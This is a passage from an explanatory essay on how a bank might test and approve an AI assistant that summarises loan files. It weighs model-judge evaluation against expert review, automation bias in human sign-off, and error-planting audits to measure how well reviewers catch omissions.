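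If the repair fixes all nine, the assistant still misses the item in 3 of the 40 files. Suppose it will summarise 500 files a month, of which 50 contain such an item. At that rate it would miss about four a month, though with only 40 test files the true number could be from one to ten. Someone with authority over lending has to decide whether that is acceptable, and should do so knowing that the number might be ten.

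That person might approve the assistant on conditions, for example that officers read the notes to the accounts themselves before they approve any loan above $5 million, and that nobody uses the summaries to reject an applicant automatically. If the supplier changed the model, the approval would lapse until the bank had rerun the 40 files and its other tests, because a new model can score higher on a leaderboard and still omit something the old one reported.

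### What a firm risks by dropping expert assessment

The bank could save money if the model judge approved summaries without involving officers. The best-documented danger is that the assistant and the judge make the same mistakes. Experiments by Kohli and by Krumdick and colleagues support this, but they don't show how often shared errors have caused losses at banks. In its guidance on model risk management, the Federal Reserve advises banks to consider risks that arise when several models rely on the same data, assumptions or methods, but the guidance doesn't extend to language models.

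Another danger is that nobody can contest a score. Suppose the supplier reports that its judge rates 94% of summaries as accurate, and the head of lending wants to launch next week. Someone has to ask whether the judge checked for one-off income, and to understand the answer. The Polish examiners could dispute GPT-4o's high marks only because they had read the drafts closely and knew the law. The company Certavixx Technologies raises this danger in its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It warns that effective challenge can quietly disappear when the evaluating system shares models or data with the system it evaluates. The argument is good, but it is an opinion about what could happen, not evidence that banks have lost the ability to object.

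Dropping expert assessment may also leave a bank with fewer people who can grade. Suppose 20 officers have experience checking summaries against full files, and 10% of them leave each year. If no one else learns, fewer than half will remain after seven years. Those who stay may be out of practice, and the bank might not notice until it needs a new checklist or a second opinion on the judge.

This loss of skill is a conjecture. Szymanski and colleagues saw experts stop grading but did not measure a decline in their judgement. Credit officers would also keep some of the skill by deciding on loans, provided they still read accounts and not only summaries. There is better evidence that people who check AI are already scarce. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which reports the views of UK firms, lists shortages of AI skills among the possible reasons for risk teams' caution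 about new systems. A bank that let its remaining expertise lapse would probably struggle to hire replacements.

### When human sign-off is a formality

Supporters of automation reply that these arguments often assume an expert with more time than real officers have. An officer who must approve 40 summaries in a seven-hour day has about ten minutes for each. That is enough to read two pages and look up a figure or two, but not to find what the summary omits from a 200-page file. The officer's signature therefore gives the bank little assurance that a summary is complete.

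There is evidence for this outside banking, from the physicians who missed most of the planted errors in AI-drafted messages and the junior accountants who tended to accept output marked as uncertain. The EU's AI Act calls the problem "automation bias" and requires developers to design high-risk systems so that their overseers can stay aware of it. A sign-off can also reveal little about the review behind it. For example, a footnote in the OCC's framework for examiners says that the OCC used AI to help prepare the document and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" it, but readers can't tell how closely.

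Some regulators and firms also doubt that a person can approve every output as systems become more autonomous. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' concern that agents will challenge the human-in-the-loop approach. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider it more important to keep overall accountability. At the Bank of England's roundtables, several participants wanted risk teams to focus more on testing and monitoring whole systems because they thought it was no longer workable to trace how a complex model turns inputs into outputs.

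The reply is a strong argument against routine approval, but it doesn't show that experts add nothing when they have time to read. Approving 500 summaries at ten minutes each takes about 83 hours a month. In that time, officers could compare about 55 summaries with their full files, at 90 minutes each. The bank could choose most of the 55 at random and the rest from summaries the judge flagged. It would learn much more about what the assistant leaves out, and the officers would keep practising the skill the bank needs.

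The drawback is that most summaries would then reach a lending decision without anyone checking them against the file. Before making the change, the bank could plant errors in 100 summaries and compare how many the officers, working at their normal pace, and the judge each catch. If the officers catch 70 and the judge 40, the ten-minute reviews are worth keeping. If the officers catch 15, the bank was wrong to rely on their signatures, and the senior manager responsible for lending could more easily defend the 55 full reviews.
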